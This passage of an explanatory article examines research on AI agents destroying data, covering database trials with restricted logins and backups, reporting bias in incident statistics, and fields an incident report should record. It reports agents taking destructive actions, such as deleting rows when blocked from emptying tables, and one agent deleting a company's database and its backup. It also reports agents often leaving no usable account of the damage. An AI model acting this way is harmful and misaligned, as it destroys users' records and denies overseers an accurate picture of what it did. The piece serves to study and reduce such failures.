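Kaya and colleagues repeated the trials with a restricted login based on each vendor's advice. On PostgreSQL, the number of lasting losses fell from 59 to 22, but the number of trials that lost original records stayed at 21. The restricted login stopped agents from deleting whole tables, including the backup copy, but still let them delete rows, which most applications need to do. On MySQL, agents that couldn't empty a table during the disk-space task deleted its rows instead in eight of 36 comparable trials. Restrictions worked much better where they blocked the command that did the harm. On Valkey, blocking the commands that empty a database cut the number of trials that lost original records from 48 to zero.

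Backups had a clearer effect. In a separate part of the study, a script carried out 22 typical mistakes on four databases, with no AI model involved, wherever a mistake was possible on that database:

| Database | Mistakes that caused lasting loss without a backup | Mistakes that did so with the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
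| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

The backups recovered all the protected records that were lost. Kaya and colleagues rightly describe this as a check that the vendors' instructions work, not an estimate of how often backups save people. They made each backup just after loading the data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake. In a real shop, restoring a copy of a SQLite file would erase every order placed since the copy was made. None of the scripted mistakes destroyed the backup itself, whereas the agent at PocketOS did. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so someone would have to find and remove it.

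A company also has to know what to restore, and the agents did not reliably report what they had damaged. In at least 149 (20%) of the 739 trials in which an agent did damage, it left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the data with an earlier copy instead of trusting the agent's description.

### Why the figures cannot be merged

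The figures of 0.8%, 6% and 40% could all be correct, because they measure different things. Averaging them, or picking the one that suits an argument, would be misleading.

Reporting bias alone can make irreversible mistakes look far more common than they are. Suppose agents make a million tool calls, 0.8% of them irreversible, and 1% of calls of either kind are mistakes. That gives 80 irreversible mistakes and 9,920 reversible ones. Suppose also that people publicly report half of the irreversible mistakes, because they have lost something, but only 0.6% of the reversible ones. The public record would then contain 40 irreversible mistakes and about 60 reversible ones, so 40% of the reports would describe a permanent loss although fewer than 1% of the mistakes were permanent. Apart from the 0.8%, these numbers are invented. If people instead reported both kinds equally often, the same 40%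 in the public record would mean that 40% of mistakes were permanent. No published data show which case is closer to the truth.

Researchers also handle missing information in different ways. Zhong and colleagues drop a report if it doesn't reveal whether the user recovered. Wang and colleagues keep it in the total and count it as unrepaired only if a source supports that. They counted 42 of their 695 incidents as unrepaired, or 6%. If only 105 of those incidents had revealed the outcome, Zhong and colleagues' method would have given 40%.

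How common agent damage appears to be also depends on the total it is measured against. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) found 188 cases in which an agent did damage without an attacker, out of 7,246 public reports of AI incidents (2.6%). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found 92 failures without an adversary among 487 records (19%), and 87 of the 92 harmed somebody. The registry includes only events with a mechanism specific to agents, while the other count started from AI incidents in general. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. One record can stand for a single lost folder or for a campaign with thousands of victims.

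Most of the evidence also comes from programming. Zhong and colleagues studied agents that work with files on a user's computer, and 26 of the 38 systems in Hapuarachchi's survey of everyday use are coding harnesses. Programmers often keep their work in Git, so they may recover more easily than other people. But they give agents access to command lines and live servers, where one mistake can destroy a great deal. Neither group of reports contains much evidence about agents that charge cards and report defaults, which the energy company would need.

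The database experiment avoids reporting bias because the researchers recorded every trial. However, they deliberately included hazards in the tasks, so the 15% loss rate does not represent ordinary database jobs. The models were also small enough to run on a laptop. Stronger models would presumably make fewer clumsy errors, such as forgetting to switch databases on Valkey, but it is less clear that they would lose less data overall. In a smaller set of trials, a model with 35 billion parameters was much better at routine tasks on MongoDB and Valkey, yet it caused lasting loss in 12.7% of trials, compared with 10.8% and 12.0% for two smaller models from the same family. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was far more capable than any of these models.

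### What incident reports should record

Better records would answer some of these questions with little extra effort. Kumar and colleagues wanted to include reversibility in their registry, but too few sources mentioned it for the field to be usable. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also didn't say whether any safeguard had worked. Wang and colleagues found that the two main incident databases also leave out how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether there was a checkpoint.

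News coverage tends to supply the size of the deletion instead. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* has both numbers in its headline, but 48,000 files with a fresh backup are a smaller loss than one unsaved manuscript. A useful report on the energy account would look more like this, with invented details where the case has none:

| What to record | Entry for the energy account |
|---|---|
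| What the agent changed | Account status, a £40 charge, one email, one default report |
| Last human involvement | A clerk started the overnight run; nobody approved the four actions |
| Copies and their location | Database backup, 30 days, with a login the agent doesn't have |
| Time until discovery | Ten days, when the customer telephoned |
| What people restored | Account status on day 12, by a database administrator |
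| What people compensated | The £40 fee and £25 in overdraft charges, on day 14 |
| What remains | A lender refused a mortgage on day 6 and has not reconsidered |
| Who judged the repair acceptable | The company did; the customer did not |
| Others affected | The customer's partner, who had applied for the same mortgage |

Separate entries for restoration and compensation matter because a single "recovered" box would hide the mortgage. Where the copies were kept also matters, because it decided the outcome at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. A report should state when something is unknown, so that later researchers don't have to guess whether a missing entry means success.

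Even excellent incident reports can't be used to calculate how often failures are recovered, because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to describe. Aviation has the same problem. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in the industry, and Kumar and colleagues note that it warns against using them to estimate how often anything happens. For agents, the missing figure is the total number of actions, which the harness logs. A company could publish how many actions its agents took in a month, how many mistakes it found by checking a random sample, and what had become of each mistake after a day, a month and a year. It would have to include the mistakes that a clerk fixed in two minutes, since those never get reported on GitHub or in a newspaper.
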